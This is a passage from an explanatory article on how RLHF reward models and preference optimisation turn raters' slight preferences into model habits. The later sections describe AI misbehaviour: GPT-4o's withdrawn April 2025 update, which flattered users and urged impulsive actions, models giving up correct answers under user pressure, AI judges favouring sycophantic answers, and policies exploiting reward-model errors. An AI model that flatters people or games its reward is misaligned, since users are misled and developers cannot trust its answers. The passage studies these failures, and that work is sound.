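Raters mostly preferred confident answers to uncertain ones. In HH-RLHF, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question lost 14 points. Answers with cautious, noncommittal framing lost 21 points in LMArena, and those that expressed uncertainty instead of answering lost 10 in PRISM. Reddit users favored definitive answers by 8 points. *Feedback Forensics* reports a strength of 0.10 for confident statements in both LMArena and PRISM.

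These features group uncertain answers with evasive ones. The HH-RLHF feature covers answers that are uncertain or deflect "instead of giving a direct, specific answer". The hedged answer in the medicines pair does not deflect, so knowing that the same raters disliked deflection does not help predict how they would have judged it.

Of 10,000 LMArena pairs, about 700 contain an answer that refuses more than the other, and those answers lose about 525 more times than they win. Answers that admit more limits or uncertainty lose about 490 more times than they win. If the AI judge counted every refusal as an admission of limits, refusals alone would account for the entire penalty for admitting limits or uncertainty. The real overlap is probably smaller, but given these rough figures, it remains possible that voters disliked refusals and were indifferent to honest doubt.

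The preference for confidence holds up better. Even if the non-refusing answer counted as the more confident one in all 700 of those pairs, the more confident answer would still win about 56% of the other pairs. However, the answers that the AI judge marked as more accurate also tended to be the ones it marked as more confident, longer and better structured, so voters could have been responding to any of these traits.

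Raters did not always prefer certainty. On PRISM's contentious questions, answers lost 8 points for asserting definitive opinions and 14 for declining to give any opinion. In Community Alignment, answers that depended on the user's circumstances did about as well as firm recommendations. Raters seem to accept a qualification that fits the question, at least when the answer is still useful.

Neither study can show whether raters rewarded justified confidence. Movva and colleagues left out questions with an objectively correct answer because correctness might decide those votes and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. They also computed the features from the answers alone, so a needless warning and a necessary one can look the same. Findeis and colleagues kept factual questions, but relied only on the AI judge's unreliable verdicts to assess accuracy.

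Both groups of researchers stress that their results are correlations, which don't establish why people vote as they do. A model can still learn from a correlation, whether or not it reflects the rater's motive. In Community Alignment, for example, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability lost 34 points. Raters more likely found the advice irrelevant than objected to its politics, since three quarters of them placed themselves in the centre or on the left. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event and was advised to rent or buy second-hand.

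A reward model trained on those choices could penalize responses that discuss sustainability, even when a user asks about it. Movva and colleagues see a similar risk in HH-RLHF, where raters may have wanted a useful answer whenever one was possible. A model could learn to avoid expressing uncertainty altogether, which they note would fit earlier findings of overconfidence after training on that dataset.

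### Experts, other people and AI raters

MultiPref is a dataset of 10,000 response pairs, each judged by two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo. Findeis and colleagues found that all three types of annotator favoured similar traits, but to different degrees. The preference for length had a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 for experts, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. The preference for formal language rose from about 0.10 for experts to 0.17 for GPT-4 Turbo, and the preference for formatting increased in the same order.

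The researchers suggest that non-experts may rely on simpler rules of thumb than experts do, and that the AI rater may rely on them even more. Experts may also notice mistakes that outweigh a good layout, but the study tested neither explanation. The differences are modest. By these figures, experts picked the longer answer about 66% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo about 70%. Confidence was not among the five traits with the largest gaps, so there is little sign that experts would correct a general preference for confident-sounding answers.

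### What finished models are like

Findeis and colleagues also applied their measure to six models from 2025. They gave each model the same 500 LMArena prompts and had the AI judge compare its answers with GPT-4o's. Here a strength of 1 would mean that a model showed more of a trait than GPT-4o every time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote longer answers than GPT-4o (0.70) and made more confident statements (0.54), as might be expected of a model built to please LMArena voters. But GPT-5 wrote shorter answers (−0.21) and used much less bold and italic type (−0.65), although voters had favoured longer, more formatted answers. Developers evidently do not just reproduce the average preferences in public datasets.

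All six models made more confident statements than GPT-4o, with Claude Sonnet 4 the closest at 0.08. Grok 4 scored 0.27 on confidence and 0.37 on admitting limits or uncertainty, so a model can state most things more firmly and still say more often what it does not know.

In a later version of the study, Findeis and colleagues followed three model families for about a year, up to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.3-Chat and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The families became more alike in how often they complimented the user, but their use of bold and italics remained very different. OpenAI's chat models changed more from version to version than Claude or Gemini did.

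The largest contrast was between two versions of Llama 4 Maverick. In April 2025, Meta released one for anyone to download, while a different, experimental version competed on LMArena. The LMArena version was longer (0.97), used more bold and italics (0.96) and sounded more enthusiastic (0.95) than the public one. Voters' preference for length and formatting would have favoured it, but enthusiasm had a strength of only 0.03 in the LMArena votes from 2024. The comparison doesn't cover how Meta trained either version, so it cannot show whether training amplified voters' slight preference for enthusiasm.

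## How a reward model learns from comparisons, and what it exaggerates

A reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen, so it must generalise from the choices in its training data. It can learn a rater's slight preference at about the right strength, or exaggerate it beyond what any rater wanted. The outcome depends partly on what the raters could judge and partly on the language model the developer started from.

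### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength and treats each comparison as a noisy reading of those strengths. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a judge picks item i over item j with probability

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

An item three times as strong as its rival wins three times in four. Strengths have to be positive, so developers usually write each one as e^r, where the score r can be any number. The probability then depends only on the gap between the two scores:

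P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

A gap of 0 between two responses' scores means even odds, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the higher-scored response is preferred, and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score of 5 is meaningful only when compared with another score.

To turn a language model into a reward model, a developer replaces the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs the score, usually from the model's internal state at the last token of the answer. Training then looks for parameters that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair it tries to reduce the loss

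loss = −ln σ(d), where d = r_chosen − r_rejected

If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. The gradient shows how the loss responds to a small change in the model's parameters:

gradient of the loss = −(1 − σ(d)) × gradient of d

The factor 1 − σ(d) is the probability the model gave to the answer the rater rejected. When the chosen answer already leads by 4 points, this factor is about 0.02, so the pair barely changes the model. It is 0.5 when the scores are tied and 0.88 when the chosen answer trails by 2 points. Close pairs and pairs the model ranks wrongly therefore keep changing the model long after it has learned the easy ones. In close pairs, raters often have little except manner to judge by.

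Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed in *When Distance Distracts* that the size of a gradient update depends on a second factor, which is how differently the model represents the two answers internally. If the two representations are nearly identical, any change that raises one score also raises the other, so the pair has little effect even when the model ranks it wrongly. Among pairs on which the model was equally wrong, updates still grew with the distance between the two representations. On RewardBench, the weakest updates came from the reasoning questions, where a correct solution is often paired with a near-copy containing one mistake.

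Suppose two answers to the medicines question differ only in the maximum dose, and one of the doses is dangerous. The choice would be easy for a pharmacist, but the reward model would learn slowly from it because the texts are so alike. A pair with one answer in bullets and the other in prose would probably change the model much faster. Xie and colleagues warn that reward models may overemphasise superficial differences for this reason, though they did not test this contrast between facts and layout. Their remedy gives each pair a weight that shrinks as the distance between its answers grows. In tests on two small models, it improved results on RewardBench's reasoning questions by more than 5%.

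### How a slight tilt adds up

Suppose raters compare pairs in which both answers are correct and one is more direct, and they choose the more direct answer 52% of the time. Anyone who looked through a few dozen of these choices would see no pattern. The score gap that predicts a 52% win rate is

ln(0.52 / 0.48) ≈ 0.08

The standard error, which measures how far chance alone would typically move this estimate, is 1 / √(n × 0.52 × 0.48) for n pairs. With 100 pairs it is 0.2, more than twice the size of the tilt. With 10,000 pairs it is 0.02, a quarter of the tilt, so the reward model can learn the preference even though it can't be detected from any single choice.

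At the start of training, direct and less direct answers have the same score, so every pair contributes a gradient of 0.5 towards the answer the rater chose. Raters chose the direct answer in 5,200 pairs and the less direct one in 4,800, which leaves a net gradient of 200 towards directness. As the gap between the scores widens, each of the 5,200 pairs contributes less and each of the 4,800 contributes more. The two totals balance at a gap of 0.08, where 5,200 × 0.48 equals 4,800 × 0.52.

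Careless rating weakens a tilt like this without removing it, because random mistakes cancel out over thousands of pairs and a habit that many raters share remains. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a rater who either considers a pair carefully or picks at random, and they cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets. If raters flipped a coin on 40% of pairs, about 20% of their labels would differ from the choice they would have made with care. The 52% would shrink to 51.2% and the score gap to about 0.05, which is still more than twice the standard error.

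A reward model needs far fewer pairs to learn a preference when that preference is consistent. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) started with a preference dataset cleared of format biases and added biased pairs that made up less than 1% of the data. Reward models trained on this data developed substantial biases towards particular formats, presumably because little else in the data counteracted them.

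The 52% calculation assumes that the two answers differ only in directness. In ordinary data, the more direct answer is often also shorter or more confident. Separating the effects of these features takes more data, and a reward model that fails to separate them may reward directness when raters actually liked brevity.

### When raters cannot check the facts

A reward model can also rank a wrong answer first even when it reproduces raters' choices accurately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that being correct adds 2 points to an answer's score and being direct adds 0.5. If one answer to the medicines question is correct but hedged and the other is direct but wrong, the correct answer leads by 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 points, so the model predicts that raters will choose it 82% of the time.

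Now suppose raters can seldom check the facts, so their choices make correctness worth only 0.4 points. They like directness as much as before, so the correct answer now scores 0.1 points below the wrong one, and its predicted win rate drops to 47.5%.

Raters need not be especially careless to produce a weight of 0.4. If two answers are equally direct and one is wrong, a weight of 2 means that raters choose the correct one 88% of the time. Raters who could check the facts in only a quarter of such pairs, and guessed in the rest, would choose correctly about 60% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of 0.4.

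More comparisons from the same raters would not help, since they would only make the 0.4 estimate more precise. The base language model may even contain the correct dose, but training pushes the reward model to use that information only as far as the raters' choices reflect it. Raters can see directness in every pair, so its weight isn't reduced in the same way. This is consistent with the low scores that reward models tend to give hedged answers.

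### Testing reward models with rewritten answers

To test whether reward models exaggerate human preferences, researchers need pairs of responses that differ in one feature at a time. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built such pairs for five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They define vagueness as making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

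GPT-4o first answered a question and then rewrote its answer to add more of one feature, such as technical terms. Rewriting can change other things too, for example by smoothing the prose, so GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to take the feature out again. The researchers compared these two rewrites. Because both had been rewritten, side effects of rewriting should affect them about equally.

Each feature had 100 questions. Those for length, structure and jargon came from LMArena, while the sycophancy questions were generated to contain an opinion, such as a suggestion that modern art is lazy. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Online workers judged four features, and the researchers judged vagueness themselves because its questions were about research on language processing and needed expertise.

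Four reward models then scored the pairs. They were built on Gemma and Llama models of different sizes and all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data. On average, their rankings differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs. They scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. They scored the version with more jargon higher 47.5% of the time, while people chose it 20.9% of the time. They also scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked structure about as much, and disagreement was low.

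Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly each feature correlated with the choices, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average across the five features was −0.12 for people, a slight preference for the version with less of the feature, and +0.36 for the reward models, a stronger preference for the version with more of it.

The training data seems to explain part of this. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs where only one answer was structured, raters had chosen the structured one 65.5% of the time. Where only one answer contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Converted as in the directness example, these rates correspond to score gaps of about 0.64 and 0.18.

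The figures for jargon don't support the researchers' suggestion that reward models amplify such tilts. The reward models scored the jargon-heavy version higher in 47.5% of the rewritten pairs, less than its 54.4% win rate in the training data. People's preference for that version, however, fell to 20.9% once jargon was the main difference between the answers. In ordinary data, jargon probably often comes with real expertise. If examples rarely separate the two, a reward model can't easily learn to distinguish them, and it then overvalues jargon compared with what people want, even if not compared with the labels.

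As judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the more sycophantic answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time. People chose it about 50% of the time, and the reward models somewhat less often than that. A developer who replaces human raters with AI judges could therefore introduce a preference for sycophancy that the human data did not contain.

### Repairing the reward model with counter-examples

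To correct these preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues added new training pairs. They took existing pairs in which neither answer had the feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. The chosen answer stayed the same, so the reward model was trained on examples in which the answer with jargon, for instance, lost. Adding 500 to 1,000 pairs per feature was enough to change the scores, and RewardBench results stayed essentially the same.

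Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the change varied widely by feature. The table lists each feature's change in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in how often the version with more of it scored higher | Change in disagreement with people | 95% confidence interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
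| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only vagueness and jargon improved by more than chance could easily explain. The largest improvement depends on the researchers' own judgements, and they knew what they were testing. Disagreement may even have grown for sycophancy and structure. The reward models had not originally overvalued these features, so training against them pushed the scores below what people wanted.

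The method's added pairs always put the feature on the losing side, so they train the reward model to score jargon lower, whereas a developer would want the score to depend on whether jargon suits the reader. The same limitation applies to other features of manner. The tests also used single questions in English, a narrow basis for judging sycophancy because people often push back over several turns.

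Developers can remove suspect data instead of adding to it, but in *From Lists to Emojis*, filtering out biased pairs discarded a large part of the training set and produced less capable models.

### One score for raters who disagree

The examples so far have assumed that all raters share the same preferences. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, considers a case where 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. The Bradley-Terry score gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41 in favour of directness. The gap would be the same if every rater were undecided and picked the direct answer six times in ten. A developer therefore can't tell from the score whether there are two groups who could be served by giving them different answers.

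Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instruction the rater was following. They proved that when there is hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data and raters who compare all pairs of answers equally often.

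The Borda count reflects how often people prefer an answer, but largely leaves out how much it matters to them. The researchers imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users come from richer families, find the information a slight nuisance and lose 1 unit of benefit each. The other 20% gain 10 units each because they learn how to pay for college. Including the information is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units per user on average. But it wins only 20% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score answers without it higher.

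Ignoring how strongly people prefer an answer can also be a safeguard, since a rule that counted intensity would give extreme users more influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, found that this problem arises even with only two kinds of rater and two answers, and that the error in the learned scores can be arbitrarily large in that case.

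Raters can exploit the voting rule too. Someone who wants blunter answers could mark down every hedged one, including those they think are better, to lower the average for hedging. These studies show no sign that raters do this, but a few determined people could have a noticeable effect in a small pool of raters.

The choice of answers to compare also affects the scores. Suppose raters see three answers to the medicines question: a direct yes, a hedged yes and a refusal. They prefer the hedged answer to the direct one 56% of the time. The refusal loses to the direct answer 70% of the time and to the hedged answer 60% of the time, which can happen if some cautious raters like refusals. The hedged answer scores higher because its average win rate is 58%, compared with 57% for the direct answer.

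Now the developer adds a second refusal that differs from the first by a few words. The direct answer's average rises to (44 + 70 + 70) / 3, or about 61%, while the hedged answer's average rises only to (56 + 60 + 60) / 3, or about 59%. The direct answer now has the higher average, although nobody's preferences have changed.

Procaccia and colleagues call such near-duplicates clones and have proved that standard reward-model training is sensitive to them. Their alternative gives an answer less weight when other answers are similar to it, so two near-copies share roughly the weight of one. They tested both methods on descriptions of Paris, using GPT-4o-mini to write the descriptions and play three types of rater. When they added clones, the highest-scoring topic under standard training changed from romance to art, while the scores under the weighted method barely changed. This is one artificial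 example, and the researchers say it doesn't show how common the problem is. Still, language models write most of the answers in preference datasets, and a model often answers the same question in similar ways.

A reward model can keep disagreement visible by outputting a range of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one to estimate each answer's average score and how widely that score varies with hidden context. They tested it on HH-RLHF, where raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores with the helpfulness data alone and 77% with the harmlessness data alone, but only 53% with both together. This drop shows that the method detected a conflict that was not labeled in the data.

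A developer can then rank answers by the low end of their range, which penalises those that some raters would strongly reject. With a version of the method that estimated the whole range, this ranking reduced the share of cases in which a harmful answer outscored a safe one from 25% under standard training to 13%. Accuracy on helpfulness dropped by two points. A wide range indicates disagreement about what makes a good answer, not doubt about the answer's facts.

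Gârbacea would go further and give each user a personal reward, within safety limits that apply to everyone. Personal rewards make sense for lists, formality or the amount of detail. They are harder to defend for expressions of doubt, because disliking caveats does not make a user more likely to be right about the medicines.

### What the base model brings

Two developers could use the same raters, answers and training method and still end up with different reward models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

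In earlier work by the same group, a Gemma-based reward model scored variants of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The larger study used 54 versions of the question and word lists from psychology. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever, as we would expect if it reflected values and not just how common the words were.

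The same difference appeared in the token probabilities of the underlying language models, even before any instruction training. Christian and colleagues also used the mathematics behind DPO to treat the difference between two language models as a reward, in this case the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. "Freedom" scored highest and, apart from a formatting mark, "Love" scored lowest. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models they tried, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

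To see whether preference data would remove the difference between Llama and Gemma reward models, the researchers trained their own on a small version of each, with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start and narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then stopped narrowing. In further runs with different amounts of data, bringing the two close together took roughly 100,000 pairs or more.

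That figure doesn't apply to all reward models. Those built on Alibaba's Qwen models still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs. Another research group's Llama and Gemma reward models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though this may be because their training method was designed to preserve more of the base model.

The gradient may explain this persistence, although the study did not test this. Few preference pairs depend on whether freedom matters more than love. Once the reward model ranks its training pairs correctly, they contribute little to the gradient, so there is little to move its scores on other matters from their starting values.

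The experiments examined values in one-word answers and did not measure directness, formality or expressions of doubt. Christian and colleagues believe that preference training deals effectively with style and tone, so the base model may affect these less than it affects values. But if a developer changes the base model and keeps the old preference data, the new reward model may still score answers differently from the old one.

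### Separate scores for separate qualities

Much of this trouble comes from reducing all the qualities of an answer to one number. The main alternative is a reward model that scores attributes such as correctness, helpfulness and length separately, so that the developer can combine the scores in a weighted sum. In the medicines example, the developer could see how much an answer gained from being direct and reduce that weight without changing the others.

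Such a model needs ratings of each attribute, such as the five-point ratings that Nvidia's raters gave before making their comparisons. These ratings cost more to collect than simple choices. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, add that an attribute score can be as opaque as a single overall score. For example, a low helpfulness score doesn't show what was unhelpful about the response.

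Developers can combine ratings and comparisons, and *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) gives a mathematical argument that the two support each other. The function σ has a slope of at most one quarter, so an error in the score gap changes the predicted win rate by at most a quarter as much. If the gap is wrong by 0.2, the win rate is off by at most 5 percentage points. Training that makes individual scores more accurate therefore also improves predictions about pairs. The argument assumes that each answer has a true score, which is doubtful when raters want different things.

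Zhang and colleagues tried to get readable parts without the extra ratings. They trained a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues used to find differences between answers, on the internal states of a Llama model as it read ordinary text. This gave them tens of thousands of candidate features. They then trained a reward model on normal preference pairs, with a score that is a weighted sum of the features active in an answer:

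score = w_1 × z_1 + w_2 × z_2 + ...

Here z is how active a feature is and w is its weight. GPT-4o wrote descriptions of the features from texts that activated them. One responds to calculations and programming, another to ethical considerations such as privacy. When the researchers changed the weights of some safety-related features, scores on the targeted safety questions shifted, while other scores hardly changed. They also report better results than conventional reward models on RewardBench 2.

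The feature descriptions are less exact than the sum suggests. GPT-4o's description of the calculation feature also mentions "narrative elements with a technical or structured theme", so a developer who raised that feature's weight could not be sure what else the change would reward. Many features were active too rarely to be described.

Separate scores also don't help raters check facts. A developer can set the weight of correctness back to 2, but if the raters who scored correctness couldn't check the dose, the wrong answer may get the top score for correctness too.

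## How optimisation turns a slight preference into a default manner

When raters pick the more direct of two answers 52% of the time, the reward model learns to score directness about 0.08 points higher. A policy that copied the raters' choices would also give the more direct answer 52% of the time, and no user would notice. But reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards high scores, and the highest-scoring policy would choose the more direct answer every time, however small its lead. The KL penalty limits this push, so its size largely determines how strong the finished habit is.

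### The best policy under a KL penalty

For one prompt, let p0(y) be the probability that the starting model writes answer y, p(y) the policy's probability of writing it, and r(y) its score. With a KL coefficient c, training tries to maximise

average of r(y) − c × average of ln(p(y) / p0(y))

Both averages run over the answers the policy writes. The second is the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model. The policy that maximises the whole expression is

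p*(y) = p0(y) × e^(r(y)/c) / Z

Z is the sum of p0(y) × e^(r(y)/c) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The proof is short. Rearranging the formula gives r(y) = c × ln(p*(y) / p0(y)) + c × ln Z. Putting this in place of r(y) in the objective makes p0 cancel and leaves

c × ln Z − c × KL(p, p*)

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so no policy does better than p*.

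In the directness example, the optimal policy's odds of giving a direct answer are e^(0.08/c) times the starting model's. The table shows how often the optimal policy is direct when the starting model is direct 50% or 10% of the time.

| KL coefficient | Direct answers, starting from 50% | Direct answers, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 86% |

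If the policy starts out giving direct and hedged answers equally often, a coefficient of 1 makes it direct 52% of the time, matching the raters' preference. At 0.02 it is almost always direct, and the 48% of choices that favoured the hedged answer have almost no influence on what users see. Only the ratio of the score gap to the coefficient matters, so if the reward model doubles the gap, the effect is the same as halving the coefficient.

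Optimisation amplifies mistakes in the same way. In the previous section's example, raters could seldom check the facts, so a direct but wrong answer about the two medicines ended up 0.1 points ahead of a correct, hedged one. If the two answers start out equally likely, a coefficient of 0.1 raises the wrong answer's probability to 73%, and a coefficient of 0.02 raises it to 99%.

Traits that raters don't care about, and that earn no score, can also change. Suppose 70% of the starting model's direct answers are formal and 30% of its hedged ones are. Half its answers are direct at first, so half are formal. Formal answers rise to 58% when direct answers reach 69%, and to 69% when direct answers reach 98%.

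Real training may stop well short of these figures. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the same formula in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* but call it an idealisation, because developers fit reward models to a limited number of comparisons, and the policy's capacity and the available computing power limit the optimisation. The directness example also leaves out the possibility that the policy will produce answers that exploit errors in the reward model.

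### The same optimum without a reward model

DPO uses the rearranged formula, which expresses an answer's score through the probabilities that the optimal policy and the starting model give it. The Bradley-Terry loss needs only the difference between two scores, so the awkward term c × ln Z drops out. What remains is the DPO loss:

loss = −ln σ(c × [ln(p(chosen) / p0(chosen)) − ln(p(rejected) / p0(rejected))])

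DPO scores an answer as c × ln(p(y) / p0(y)). With the same 52% preference for direct answers, the average loss is still lowest at a score gap of 0.08, so DPO trains the model towards the amplified percentages in the table even without reinforcement learning.

In practice DPO can miss this target. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so the policy can make both answers less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. The lost probability goes to answers that no rater has seen. Most datasets contain each pair once, with one label. The loss for a single pair keeps falling as the gap widens, so a policy that can memorise individual pairs may go far beyond 0.08 unless the developer stops training early. A reward model can memorise pairs too, but the developer still applies a KL penalty to the policy's own answers.

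### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the new version was markedly sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users or flattered them at the expense of accuracy. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began rolling out the update in ChatGPT on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, it had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

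In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. OpenAI combines several reward signals during reinforcement learning, such as correctness, safety, fit with the Model Spec and whether users like the answers. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data.

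Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An example with invented numbers shows how small a change in reward can make flattery the more common answer. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.10 points lower than a plain one, and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score it 0.20 points higher. With only the primary signal, a KL coefficient of 0.05 and a starting policy that gives both answers equally often, the trained policy flatters 12% of the time. If the developer instead weights the primary signal at 0.6 and the user ratings at 0.4, the flattering answer scores 0.02 points higher overall and the policy flatters 60% of the time.

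OpenAI had little warning from its tests before launch. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one, seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges its A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so this check had much the same bias as the new reward. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its changed tone and style. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

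Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let problems with personality, reliability or deception block a launch even when A/B results were good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, run a trial phase for volunteers and publish fuller release notes. In its first account, it had said it would weight feedback towards long-term satisfaction and offer users a choice of default personalities.

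The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and gave no figures. It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much that signal contributed. OpenAI also thinks memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it has no evidence of a broad effect.

### When agreement earns a higher score

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues linked sycophancy to preference data. They found that assistants already on the market were widely sycophantic, and that people and reward models often preferred well-written sycophantic answers. Answers that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to be chosen, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

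Shapira and colleagues derived the condition under which a preference in the data makes the policy more sycophantic. For a prompt that contains a mistaken belief, they divide the starting model's possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. Within each group, they average e^(r/c), the factor by which the optimum boosts an answer before normalising. The policy becomes more sycophantic on that prompt exactly when the agreeing group has the higher average. If the starting model nearly always corrects the mistake, the change is small either way, because there are few agreeing answers to boost.

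With a large KL coefficient, the group of answers with the higher mean score becomes more common. With a small one, a few outstanding answers can reverse the result. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, which is very well written, scores 2. Corrections have the higher mean, 1 against 0.2, and with a coefficient of 1 agreement falls from 50% to 38%. With a coefficient of 0.25, agreement rises to 85% because the optimum heavily favours the well-written minority. A developer who compared only the mean scores would have wrongly predicted a fall in this second case.

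To see how often reward models favour agreement, the researchers added a user's wrong belief to factual questions. They then generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. A model wrote these answers under instructions to agree or correct, so they may not match what a policy would write without those instructions.

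The measured scores predicted the effect of optimisation. The researchers used best-of-N selection, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. Sycophancy grew with N on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and fell on the others. The same reward model can therefore make a language model more honest about one misconception and more compliant about another. A model trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than it had been before that training.

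Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for any answer that agrees with a false belief, just large enough to keep agreement from rising. In the example with a coefficient of 0.25, a penalty of about 0.43 points would bring agreement back to 50%. They have proved that this changes the policy as little as possible, but they haven't trained a model with it. The method also needs a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build because people often imply a belief without stating it. A policy trained against a faulty detector could learn to exploit its faults.

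### Traits that nobody ranked

Preference training can make a model more sycophantic even when the preferred answers are no more agreeable than the rejected ones. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, whose developers released its training data and intermediate versions. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly and challenged its answers with 11 differently worded user objections, ranging from "Are you sure?" to a claim that a textbook disagreed. The 7-billion-parameter version gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after preference training with DPO.

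The DPO data did not obviously favour agreeing with users who were wrong. Among about 260,000 pairs, Blank and colleagues found 11 in which a user corrected a fact, and the assistant did not abandon a correct answer under pressure in any of them. When only one of the two answers endorsed a user's false belief, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time.

The cause seems to be which model wrote each answer. For nearly half of the pairs, OLMo's developers took the preferred answer from Qwen3-32B, a fairly large model, and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small one. They assumed the larger model would write better and did not ask anyone to compare the two answers. When users objected, Qwen3-32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time. When the labels were swapped so that the small model's answers were preferred,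 the figure was 0.6%.

The DPO loss may explain why. If one model writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. Anything more typical of Qwen3-32B, which wrote the preferred answers, than of the other model then scores higher, including habits that barely show in any single answer. Blank and colleagues trained 15 policies on answers from different pairs of models, and the log-ratio of the paired models' sycophancy rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the policies' rates. Six other methods that learn from preferred and rejected answers raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO. Imitating only the preferred answers produced less than half of the increase, so the contrast with the rejected answers matters.

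The cause is not entirely certain, because the more sycophantic writer in these experiments was often also the larger and more capable model. The policy may have learned to resemble a larger model in many ways, including its sycophancy. The result is much the same for a developer, since data meant to improve quality also brought an agreeable manner.

### How much comes from earlier stages

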